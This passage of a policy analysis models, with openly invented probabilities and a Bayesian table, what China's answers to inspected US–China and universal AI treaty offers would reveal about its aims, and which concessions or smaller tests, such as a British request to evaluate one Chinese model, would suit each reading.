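China would accept the first two offers under every reading, so its acceptance reveals almost nothing about what it wants. Those are also the only two offers anyone has made. The UN Dialogue exists, and Trump and Xi have agreed on the incident channel. Both may still be worth having.

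China's answers to the two offers with inspections would distinguish the readings much better, especially if it had to answer both. Suppose an analyst initially gives each reading a 25% chance. The analyst puts the probability that China would accept the core at 0.6 under the binding-treaty and direct-deal readings and 0.1 under the other two. For the universal treaty, the probabilities are 0.6 under the binding-treaty reading, 0.2 under the direct-deal reading and 0.05 under the other two. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two answers as independent under each reading.

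| China's answer | Binding treaty | Forum | Direct deal | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts both** | 73% | 1% | 24% | 1% |
| **Accepts only the US–China core** | 26% | 10% | 53% | 10% |
| **Accepts only the universal treaty** | 59% | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| **Refuses both** | 7% | 39% | 15% | 39% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

If China refused both offers, that would fit the forum and catch-up readings equally well. Negotiators could then change the terms to tell them apart. They could keep the inspectors but raise the limit so that Chinese companies could reach the American level. A government that only wanted to catch up might accept, while one that objected to foreign inspection would still refuse. Negotiators could also drop the inspectors and ask for a public promise not to train models above a fixed size. A government that wanted forums could sign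 that quite easily, but one determined to catch up would refuse unless it planned to cheat.

China could also refuse for reasons that the table leaves out. Beijing might want an inspected treaty but expect the next American president to abandon it, or suspect that Washington had made the offer only to embarrass China. Negotiators could weaken these reasons by making the offer privately and starting with something small, such as the trial of slow connections at one data centre in each country.

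The most useful concession also depends on the reading. Under the binding-treaty reading, Washington would do best to offer credible enforcement against itself, such as by giving up the veto over challenge inspections. Under the direct-deal reading, looser chip controls and recognition would matter more. Under the catch-up reading, loosening chip controls would be a mistake unless China accepted a limit in exchange, because it would help China catch up without giving it a reason to stop. Under the forum reading, neither looser chip controls nor enforcement would gain much, and other governments might do better to ask for modest duties inside WAICO, such as reporting accidents.

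The United States shows no sign of making either offer with inspections, but Britain could run a smaller test in 2027. If Britain asks the G20 to endorse independent checks on developers, China can agree and leave the United States to block them. Britain would learn more by asking China for something that does not depend on the United States, such as letting a group of foreign institutes evaluate one unreleased Chinese model. It could include Brazilian or Indian experts so that China could not dismiss the request as an American operation.
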